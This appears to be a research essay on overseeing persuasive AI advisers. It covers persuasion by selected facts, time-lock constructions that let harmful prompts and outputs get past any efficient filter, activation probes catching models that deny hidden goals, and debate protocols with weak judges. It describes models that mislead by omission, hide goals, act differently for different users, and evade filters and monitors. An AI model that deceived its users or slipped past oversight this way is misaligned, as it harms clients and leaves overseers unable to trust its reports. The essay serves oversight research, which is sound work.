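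Now suppose the guardian doesn't know about the footprint. It knows only A and B, so it computes 50%, as the listener does, and a larger model would too. If person 1 had been the thief instead of person 8, A and B would still have been true and the guardian would have read the same conversation. Any deterministic method for naming the thief must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a method that names person 1 with probability *q* is wrong with probability 1 − *q* if person 1 is guilty and *q* if person 8 is, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more.

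A lack of computation and a lack of information therefore call for different remedies. A guardian that has the facts but cannot process them needs a better algorithm, more time or a more capable model. One that lacks the footprint needs to obtain it or find someone who will answer a question about it. A guardian watching an AI shopping assistant steer customers by omission lacks the footprint unless it can look up what the assistant left out.

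A guardian that has most of the facts may still be misled. The guardian with A and B has two of the three facts, yet it endorses the persuader's figure. It would have done better with B alone, which supports a belief of 25%, or with no facts at all. Learning more true facts doesn't always bring a reasoner closer to the truth, and a persuader who knows which facts the guardian has can choose a selection that looks right to it.

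### Choosing a short correction

The guardian who holds all the facts could send them all to the listener. This works well with three facts, but hardly anyone would read 200. So suppose the guardian may add at most *k* facts to what the persuader reported, and must bring the listener's belief in the false claim below 1/2.

In the example, one fact is enough, because telling the listener about the footprint lowers the belief from 50% to zero. But finding a short correction is NP-hard in general, as a reduction from set cover, another NP-complete problem, shows. Set cover asks whether at most *k* sets from a list can together contain every element. Unlike exact cover, it allows the sets to overlap.

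To turn a set cover puzzle into a correction problem, let there be *m* + 1 equally likely states, u₁ to uₘ and z. The claim E is {u₁, …, uₘ}, and the truth is z. Each fact the guardian can add corresponds to one set in the puzzle and removes the u's in that set. If *r* of the u's remain after the correction, the listener's belief in E is *r*/(*r* + 1), which is zero if *r* = 0 and at least 1/2 otherwise. The correction works if and only if its facts together remove every u, which is the set cover problem. A guardian that has to be brief therefore also faces a search problem, and no known method solves it quickly in the worst case.

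An imperfect answer is often good enough, however. A "greedy" method repeatedly adds the fact that removes the most remaining u's, until none are left. Suppose there are six u's and three facts, which remove {u₁, u₂, u₃}, {u₄, u₅, u₆} and {u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅}. The shortest correction uses the first two facts. The greedy method starts with the third, which removes four u's, and then needs both of the others to remove u₁ and u₆. It sends three facts instead of two, but the listener still ends up with the right belief.

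The greedy method cannot do much worse than this on small problems, and the loss grows slowly on large ones. If some *k* facts can remove all the u's, then at any stage they can remove the *r* that are left, so at least one of them removes *r*/*k* or more. The greedy choice removes at least as many, leaving at most *r*(1 − 1/*k*). After *t* steps, at most *m*(1 − 1/*k*)*ᵗ* of the original *m* u's remain, which is less than *m*e^(−*t*/*k*). Once *t* reaches *k* ln *m*, this number is below 1, so no u's are left. The greedy correction is longer than the shortest one by a factor of at most about ln *m*. With 1,000 u's, ln *m* is about 6.9, so if three facts could remove them all, the greedy method needs at most 21.

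The guarantee depends on every available fact in this problem counting against the claim. Real facts can also rule out alternatives to the claim. For example, if a listener already knew B, a guardian that told them the thief wears glasses would raise their suspicion of the siblings from 25% to 50%. The guardian can quickly compute the effect of the whole correction, and should do so before sending it.

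A computer can also easily find very short corrections by trying them all. There are about 167 million ways to choose up to three facts from 1,000, and a computer can test them all if each check is simple. The search becomes difficult when a correction may need many facts and the guardian cannot tell in advance which ones belong together.

### How much of this applies to real persuasion

The same shortcut helps the persuader. If a message can contain only three facts, finding the most persuasive three is a manageable search. NP-completeness is no obstacle there, because the theorem is about problems in which the selection can grow with the number of facts. Long conversations allow larger selections. The AI persuaders in the British policy experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and there are roughly 3 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 37 facts from 100. However, a persuader needs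 only a good enough selection, not the best one.

Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy. If each fact is a random draw from a normal distribution, and the persuader wants the listener to believe that the distribution's average is high, it can report the highest draws. These facts don't change one another's meaning the way the glasses and the car do. A restaurant solves a problem of this kind when it prints only its best reviews, and a proof that the worst case is hard doesn't make this case harder. If an AI persuader can choose which claims to argue for, it will presumably prefer those for which supporting facts are easy to find.

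In other models of persuasion, the difficulty depends on the details of the set-up. Antic and Chakraborty (2024), in *Selected Facts*, studied a sender who must supply facts to get a receiver to accept or reject a proposal. They showed that the sender's best strategies correspond to maximal-weight matchings, which are the most valuable ways to pair up items from two groups. Algorithms can find these matchings quickly relative to the size of the groups. They also let the receiver specify in advance which facts are admissible, and worked out when the receiver would want to take away the sender's freedom to select. A guardian limits this freedom in a similar way when it asks a broker for the fees and average returns of all the funds.

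Wojtowicz names the work of Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu as the closest to his own. Their *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) analyses a sender who commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The sender's best rule can be computed efficiently when the payoffs of the receiver's possible actions all follow the same distribution. When each action has its own distribution, computing the best result the sender can expect is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Both results concern the best possible persuasion, so a sender who accepts a less effective rule may face an easier problem.

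Wojtowicz's argument that checking takes linear time also assumes that the checker can go through a list of all the states. If the states are all the possible answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about a client's finances, the list has more than a billion entries, and each further question doubles it. A guardian would then need a more compact way to calculate probabilities, and computing π(E|F) directly could become slow. In that case, a more capable guardian might do better, even with no more information.

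Wojtowicz compares persuasion to mathematics, writing that proving theorems in a standard axiomatic system is also NP-complete. This is true only for proofs of bounded length. The question "Does this statement have a proof of at most 10,000 symbols?" has the right form, because a computer can check such a proof quickly. Without a limit on length, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. A fast method for informational persuasion would therefore give us a fast way to find reasonably short proofs, but would not settle every mathematical question.

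The model doesn't cover false statements or emotional appeals. A persuader willing to lie can skip the search and say that a witness saw one of the siblings take the money. An appeal to guilt or fear rules out no states, so Wojtowicz's listener would ignore it and it wouldn't change the guardian's calculation, though it might change a real client's mind.

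## A proof that some harmful outputs cannot be told from harmless ones

In Wojtowicz's model, the persuader has a hard search and the listener has an easy check, but with semiprimes (products of two primes), the checker has the hard search. Suppose a rule bans every semiprime whose smaller prime factor ends in 3. Whoever multiplied 53 by 71 to get 3763 knows that it breaks the rule. An inspector who sees only 3763 has to try dividing it by each prime from 2 upwards until reaching 53, the sixteenth. The number's last digit doesn't help, since 3953 also ends in 3 but is 59 × 67, which the rule allows.

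This search is impractical for numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to apply the rule without factoring. If the writer supplies the two factors, the inspector can check them with one multiplication and a quick test that both are prime, and then tell whether the number is banned or allowed. A writer who wants to get a banned number past the inspector will keep the factors private.

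Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that something similar can happen with text from AI models. They studied filters, programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and reject harmful ones. A guardian that reads a broker's messages is an output filter, except that it warns the client rather than blocking them.

### A puzzle that is cheap to set and slow to solve

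The main proofs use time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 to send messages to the future. The setter of a puzzle multiplies two primes to get *n*, then picks a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solver squares *r* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, then does the same to each result, for *t* squarings in total. The solution is *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

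With *n* = 3763, *r* = 2 and *t* = 1,000,000, the solver gets 4, 16 and 256. The next square, 65,536, leaves a remainder of 1565 when divided by *n*, and the solver continues from there for a million rounds in all. Each round needs the previous result, so a thousand computers would finish hardly any sooner than one.

The setter can take a shortcut because they know the factors. They compute (53 − 1) × (71 − 1) = 3640. By Euler's theorem, two exponents that differ by a multiple of 3640 give the same remainder here, so the setter can replace the exponent 2^1,000,000 with its remainder after division by 3640, which is 16. The solution is therefore 2^16 mod 3763, or 1565. This takes about 30 steps instead of a million.

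A real puzzle needs a much larger *n*, because anyone can factor 3763 and a solver would notice that the results begin to repeat within 15 squarings. In general, the time needed to set a puzzle grows only with the logarithm of *t*, while the time needed to solve it grows in proportion to *t*. For the puzzle to be secure, someone who spends much less time than solving it takes, even with many processors, must be able to guess which of two candidate solutions is right hardly better than chance.

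Nobody has proved that the squaring puzzle meets this requirement. Ball and colleagues assume that it does, and decades of experience in cryptography support this assumption, although a large enough quantum computer would break the puzzle. Some other time-lock puzzles may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left it to future work to extend their proof to every such puzzle.

### What the theorems rule out

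A prompt filter reads a user's request before the model does. Its developers may query the model as often as they like while they train the filter, and the filter has to let nearly all innocent prompts through, because otherwise it could reject everything. Ball and colleagues prove that, if the squaring puzzle is secure, some harmful prompts will get past any filter that runs much faster than the model. Specifically, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can reliably tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

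The proof works because the model has time to solve a puzzle and the filter doesn't. Each harmful prompt looks innocent, and recovering the request hidden in it requires solving the puzzle. On almost all innocent prompts, the model behaves exactly like an ordinary one, so testing it on those would reveal nothing.

Christiano's policy of rejecting whatever is unclear fails here because the harmful prompts are no less clear than the innocent ones. A filter that rejects 5% of the innocent prompts will catch only about 5% of the harmful ones.

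Ball and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the filter is faster than the model. If the filter were as powerful as the model, developers could use it instead of the model, and they would also have to make sure the filter was safe. People want a weak guardian for much the same reasons. If the model cooperates with malicious users, for example by sharing a secret key with them, the result extends to every polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model. This version needs only a weaker cryptographic assumption.

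The theorem about output filters is closer to a guardian's situation. It uses a standard of harm, H, that gives every output a score, with zero meaning harmless. Neither the model nor the filter has access to H while running, though their training may have included examples or an approximate description of it. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of H as nature's verdict on the output.

They start with any efficient model M whose outputs are varied enough, and any standard H. They then prove that there is another model, M′, and another standard, H′, such that:

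- M′ takes about as long to run as M.
- H′ counts the outputs of M′ as harmful.
- H′ agrees with H on almost everything that M writes.
- No efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M.

An "efficient" filter here may take up to 2^(ελ) steps, where λ sets the size of the primes and ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. Solving the puzzle takes 2^λ squarings, while the model's running time is only polynomial in λ. If λ were 1,000 and ε were 0.1, the filter could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, and still do no better than guessing. A filter can therefore run far longer than the model and fail. The model needs less time because it only sets the puzzle, and only H′ has to solve it.

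This is a stronger kind of failure than the one in Turing's proof, where the programmer writes D to defeat one particular checker and a different checker might handle D correctly. The same M′ defeats every efficient filter, even one whose developers know exactly how M′ and H′ work, so a persuader like M′ would not need to adapt to its guardian.

The theorem shows only that such a pair exists, not that any model in use resembles M′ or that any harm people care about resembles H′. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, point out that the proof changes the model and the standard together, so that M′ in effect sends H′ secret messages. They also note that if anyone could compute the standard of harm, it "would be a filter", and that the construction conflicts with a basic requirement of their own framework, that a system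 give acceptable results when nobody is attacking it.

Ball and colleagues grant that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their theorem is meant for cases where harm is hard to recognize, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop clients with certain characteristics. They also grant that their models may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain) that had once seemed theoretical.

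That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work on every possible model, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary broker's messages would get past a guardian. The thief in 2016 attacked programs that were already handling money, whereas someone would have to build M′ on purpose, or training would have to produce it by accident.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that may edit a prompt as well as reject it. They prove that harmful prompts can survive a given class of edits if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a model's text, can survive the same edits. No known watermark provably survives thorough rewriting, so the result doesn't cover a guardian that restates a broker's message in its own words, or one that asks for the fees in a table.

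### The person who reads the message

A message about funds affects a client only through what the client can take from it in a few minutes, and no client performs 2^λ squarings while reading. If the harm in a message depends on the solution to such a puzzle, the message therefore cannot manipulate anyone through that puzzle. This makes the standard of harm for manipulation much quicker to apply than the H′ in the proof.

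This matters because the theorem weakens as H′ gets faster. Ball and colleagues remark that they could have made H′ faster by using an easier puzzle. The proof would then rule out only filters that run for much less time than the puzzle takes. So the proof does not rule out a guardian that spends about as much computation on a message as the client's mind does.

Such a guardian would need a good model of the client, such as a program that reacted to any message as the client would. It could run the program once with the broker's message and once without, and see whether the choice of fund changed. A broker that tested 10,000 drafts on a similar program would need 10,000 runs to find the best one, but the guardian would need only two to measure that draft's effect. The guardian would need more runs if the client's reactions were partly random, but the number wouldn't grow with the broker's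 skill. With such a program, even a guardian much less capable than the broker could predict which messages would persuade the client.

The argument assumes that a person is the only reader. If the client passes the message to another AI system and acts on its reply, that system can do far more computation than a person, and the limit no longer holds.

A bigger problem is that current models of individual people are poor. A client's reaction to a sentence about Harbor's floor may depend on a brother who lost his savings, or on how tired the client is that evening, and the transcript may include neither. A broker who has talked with the client for months may well have a better model than the guardian does. The guardian's errors also matter more when the broker can choose among drafts. If the program misses one manipulative draft in 1,000, it will miss about ten of the broker's 10,000, and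 a broker who can identify those ten will send one of them.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the influence was illegitimate, since good advice also persuades people. The guardian could add a third run in which the simulated client learns every relevant fact and has an hour to think. If the simulated client then chose differently, the guardian could warn the real one. But the guardian may not have all the relevant facts, and someone would have to decide how to present them fairly, since framing can affect the choice.

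In other cases the message does nothing unusual to the reader, and the harm comes later. A manager might calmly read, understand and approve the business plan, and the harm would fall on the clients the company then drops. A simulation of the manager would show nothing wrong, because the harm depends on later events in the world, which are not bound by the reader's limits. Ball and colleagues argue that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is.

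However, a persuader usually faces the same uncertain future as the guardian. M′ doesn't have to forecast anything, because it set the puzzle that makes its output harmful. A broker doesn't control the economy of 2038. It can foresee a loss that the guardian misses only if it is better at forecasting or has private information, such as a penalty clause deep in the fund's contract. A broker that is much better at forecasting might recommend something whose dangers a weak guardian couldn't work out. To find the penalty clause, the guardian needs a copy of the contract.

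The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that manipulating a person is easier than recognizing manipulation. It is more worrying for advice with complex, delayed effects, especially when the adviser can design what it recommends, as a model does when it writes software for a customer.

### Reading the model instead of its messages

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model's architecture and weights (the numbers it learned in training) cannot make AI safe. In their words, a system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". They apply this to a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for "Scientist AIs", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check what other AI systems do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that it is unclear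 why people with such a guardrail would use the untrusted system at all.

The reply is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a guardian as capable as the persuader. But the broader conclusion goes further than the theorems, which rule out a guarantee that an outside filter will work on every possible model. Such a filter may still work well on the models people use. The theorems also don't prove that access to a model's internals would be enough.

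A guardian that could read M′'s intermediate results might find the hidden message without solving the puzzle, though, because M′ handles the primes and the message while it writes its output. In the same way, someone who has just multiplied 53 by 71 has both numbers on their scratch paper, so an inspector who can read the paper doesn't need to factor the product.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested a practical version of this in October. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The training data was 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether they contained a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false. Most of the labels followed from the transcript itself, for instance because the assistant contradicted something it had just read. Many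 transcripts ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply.

The researchers then tested lies that nobody could identify from the text. They asked two models, trained to have different hidden goals, about the same goal. Both denied having it, but one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so a guardian reading them could not have told which denial was the lie. The probe scored 99.5% at separating lies from honest denials. The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest denial, so guessing would give 50%.

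One model in the study resembles the AI broker. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers who asked about graphics processors towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny having this goal if questioned. The probe caught 94% of these false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers.

The same model behaved normally for customers on the free tier. When they asked about the hidden goal, it denied having one, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, one that might be said to "believe" it has no such goal. An auditor posing as a free customer would therefore have missed the steering, even with access to the activations.

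Results for the other models were less consistent. Across all eight models with hidden goals, the probes scored above 90% on five, 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on the last, where the researchers found evidence that the model may not have believed it had the goal. A simpler measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to admitting or denying a lie when asked whether it told the truth. It did about as well overall, with a median score of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probes.

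Probes have less of an advantage when misconduct leaves traces in the text. The researchers also tested AI agents that carried out secret side tasks on a computer. On one set of these tests, the best probe scored 98.7%, and the best outside monitor, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, scored 97.7%. The difference was larger when the threshold was set to allow only 1% false positives. At that threshold, the best probe for one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the misconduct began than an outside monitor did. But the outside monitors' high scores show that filters without access to the model's internals can be very useful, whatever is true of M′.

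Hollinsworth and colleagues did not try to detect true but misleading statements, or the intention to deceive. If a broker writes that Harbor has never paid less than 50 tokens and leaves out the averages, it has said nothing false for a probe to detect. An examiner might get around this by asking, "Do you have a reason to prefer Harbor that you haven't mentioned?" If the broker denies having one, it has told a lie that a probe could detect. This wouldn't work if the broker declines to answer. It also wouldn't work if the broker sincerely believes its bad advice, because a probe can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs.

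A user's guardian seldom has the access that any of this requires. Most people use a commercial model through an app or an API, which accepts and returns text, while the activations stay on the company's servers. Even methods that need less access than a probe have this problem. *BEAVER* (2025) describes how to calculate limits on how likely a model is to break a fixed rule. The method needs the probability the model gives each possible next word or word fragment, so it works for developers checking their own models and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but not for models behind an API.

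Hollinsworth and colleagues used open-weight models too. A user with enough hardware could run a copy of the same model alongside the broker and attach a probe to it. But the copy would also need the broker's hidden instructions, because a model's activations depend on everything it has read. The Bird Labs model steered customers or behaved normally depending on the type of customer stated in its instructions. The company that runs the broker has the weights, the activations and the instructions, but it may also earn the fee. Its customers would have to trust it to run a probe and report the results honestly, or rely on an outside auditor it gives access to.

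## Debate before a weaker judge

A client who cannot inspect the broker's activations could still have another AI system argue against the broker. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, who may know far less than either of them. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

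### How a debate narrows to one step

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who said the most true and useful things. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes among the numbers from 0 to 63, but Bob knows there are 18. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. Alice therefore has to say how many of her 19 primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. They then repeat the process on it.

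| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 in 48–55, 3 in 56–63 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 in 56–59, 1 in 60–63 | 56–59 |
| 56–59 | 2 | 1 in 56–57, 1 in 58–59 | 56–57 |
| 56–57 | 1 | 0 at 56, 1 at 57 | 57 |

Since 57 is 3 × 19, Alice loses. The judge has checked six additions and one number. With about a billion numbers (2³⁰), the debate would take 30 splits and still end at a single number. If Alice had been honest throughout, any range Bob disputed would have led to a number she had classified correctly, and Bob would have lost.

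The general result goes beyond NP, where one strong party supplies a certificate and the judge checks it. With an opponent, a polynomial-time judge can also settle whether Alice has a statement *x* that passes the judge's test H whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Theorists write this as ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, questions of this form cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

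PSPACE includes coNP, so in theory a debate can certify that a conversation contains no hidden fault. Alice claims there is none, Bob names one if he can, and the judge checks it. If Bob would always find a fault when one exists, his failure to name one proves that Alice is right.

In the theorem, "optimal play" means meeting that condition, which is demanding. The judge has little work to do because Bob does the searching. Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half of a billion numbers Alice has miscounted.

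### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but for a well-chosen X he can't tell which. If he always could, he could factor large numbers quickly by repeatedly splitting the range, as in the debate about 57.

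A judge might learn to distrust arguments of this kind, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe for making them. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

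Suppose an argument depends on all 1,000 of its steps, and exactly one is false, but neither debater can locate it. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 90% chance of finding no error. An honest argument would always pass this check. If the judge started out thinking the two kinds of argument were equally likely, a passed check should raise the probability that the argument is honest only from 50% to about 53%, or 1/(1 + 0.9). To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would need to check 950 steps.

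A judge can easily confirm a fault that someone has pointed out, but nobody can point out the fault here. Random checks do work for arguments that fail only if they contain many errors. If 50 of the 1,000 steps had to be false to overturn the conclusion, checking 100 steps at random would find at least one false step more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can rely only on arguments that are small or robust enough for random checking, unless researchers find some class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot flaws. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by small or robust arguments.

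### Asking for probabilities

One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates of this kind that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short.

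*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn, until they reach a step that a person can judge. Alice earns points if Bob's probabilities prove inconsistent from one round to the next, or wrong at the end, in the direction she predicted.

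Alice might divide the 1,000-step argument into ten parts of 100 steps each. Bob forecasts that exactly one part is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. The argument fails if any part is false, so his forecast implies that it fails. Alice picks a part and divides it into ten, and Bob gives each of these a 1% chance of being false. She then divides one of these into its ten steps, and he gives each step a 0.1% chance. The step that reaches the human judge is almost certainly true, so Bob's last figure is off by a tenth of a percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing. To gain more, she would have to know where his figures are badly wrong, but she can't locate the false step either.

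Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average winnings in this way, even when the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can also win, but only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

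For example, suppose two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 300. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because ten 1% doubts can add up to 10%. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of rounds. Three rounds would take about 4³ = 64 debates for arguments like the one about the drug, and 10³ = 1,000 for arguments that need all ten subclaims in every round, which is no better than checking every step.

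The protocol therefore fails to establish some true conclusions. If the only argument a prover can find is correct but delicate, as a long mathematical proof may be, she loses on average, because the protocol has no way to distinguish it from a false argument of the same form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

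The guarantee also holds only on average, and it does not settle what happens when human judges make systematic errors. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the right answers, so training would have to find the estimator another way. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

### Experiments with weak judges

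In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether judges could answer questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two AI debaters with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that appeared in the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single "consultant", an AI system assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

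| What the judge had | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the consultants more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reported that training debaters to win made judges more accurate. A persuader's skill is apparently much less dangerous to a judge when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

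The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked information rather than ability, and the debate supplied the missing information. The verified quotations were essential because without them a debater could have invented a story to support the wrong answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the source text, but gave a small advantage or none on the other tasks, where judge and debaters had the same information. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen rightly or wrongly. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when an opponent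 argued against it.

More recent models have done better on tasks where the judge can see everything, though not consistently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a copy of the same model criticize or endorse each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The gains below are relative to a judge who heard only the solver's defence, in points of macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem for itself.

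| Judge and stronger model | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, judging Opus 4.6 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, judging Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judging Qwen3.5-122B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B, judging gpt-oss-120B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, judging Qwen3.5-35B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

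With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. The judges that improved became about as accurate as their critics. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Later rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement.

Every strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. The models solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, since a guess between "right" and "wrong" often succeeds while a guessed program almost never does. The size of the advantage didn't predict whether debate would help. With only five pairs to go on, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that the outcome depended on whether the critic was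 better than the judge and whether the judge checked what it was told.

Other results vary with the judge too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the drop more easily than the gain (p = 0.068). In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. A broker with a hidden goal has no reason to cooperate this way.

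### A guardian as the opposing debater

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer as being in a consultancy. A client who talks only to a broker is in the same position, and Khan and colleagues' results suggest that such a client becomes easier to mislead as the broker becomes more persuasive. A guardian gives the broker an opponent, and a single warning from the guardian may provide most of the benefit if the client checks the warning.

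The most encouraging result for a weak guardian is that the critic had to be better than the judge. If this carries over, a guardian far less capable than the broker could still help, as long as it recognizes bad advice better than the client does. But Elasky and colleagues did not test a critic weaker than the solver. Their critic matched the solver and saw the same problem, and nobody had told the solver to hide anything.

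The theoretical results are less encouraging. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater that is too strong may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't avoid this problem, because its estimator uses more computation than the prover and can call on the prover's abilities as often as it needs. Their bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

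A weaker guardian can still borrow the idea of assigning probabilities to assumptions. If a broker's case for Harbor depends on 12 independent assumptions, each 95% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only about 54% (0.95¹²). The guardian can tell the client this without knowing which assumption is wrong. But this method also casts doubt on honest advice that depends on many assumptions. A stronger broker may also know which assumptions the guardian rates too highly and build its case on them.

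Real brokers also haven't agreed to any rules. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much one rule can matter. Two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to an AI judge that couldn't see the picture. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name one false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess. A broker in an ordinary conversation doesn't have to commit to one argument either. If the guardian refutes the broker's argument about returns, the broker can switch to safety, and then to how few places are left in the fund. Whoever runs the platform could require brokers to state their recommendation and main reasons at the start, but a guardian that can only send notes to the client cannot.

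Barnes and Christiano also faced debaters who made only true claims that together gave a false impression. An opponent who has to dispute one claim at a time has no false claim to attack, so Barnes and Christiano let either side ask, in any round, whether the claims so far really supported the answer. A guardian can ask this about Harbor's floor without the broker's permission, but the client still needs the averages to answer it.

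All of these experiments scored judges against known right answers. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can break vaguer questions into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they have not tested this. In a conversation about whether to leave a partner, a guardian could dispute a false claim about custody law and the client could look up the law, but no such check would settle whether the client should leave.

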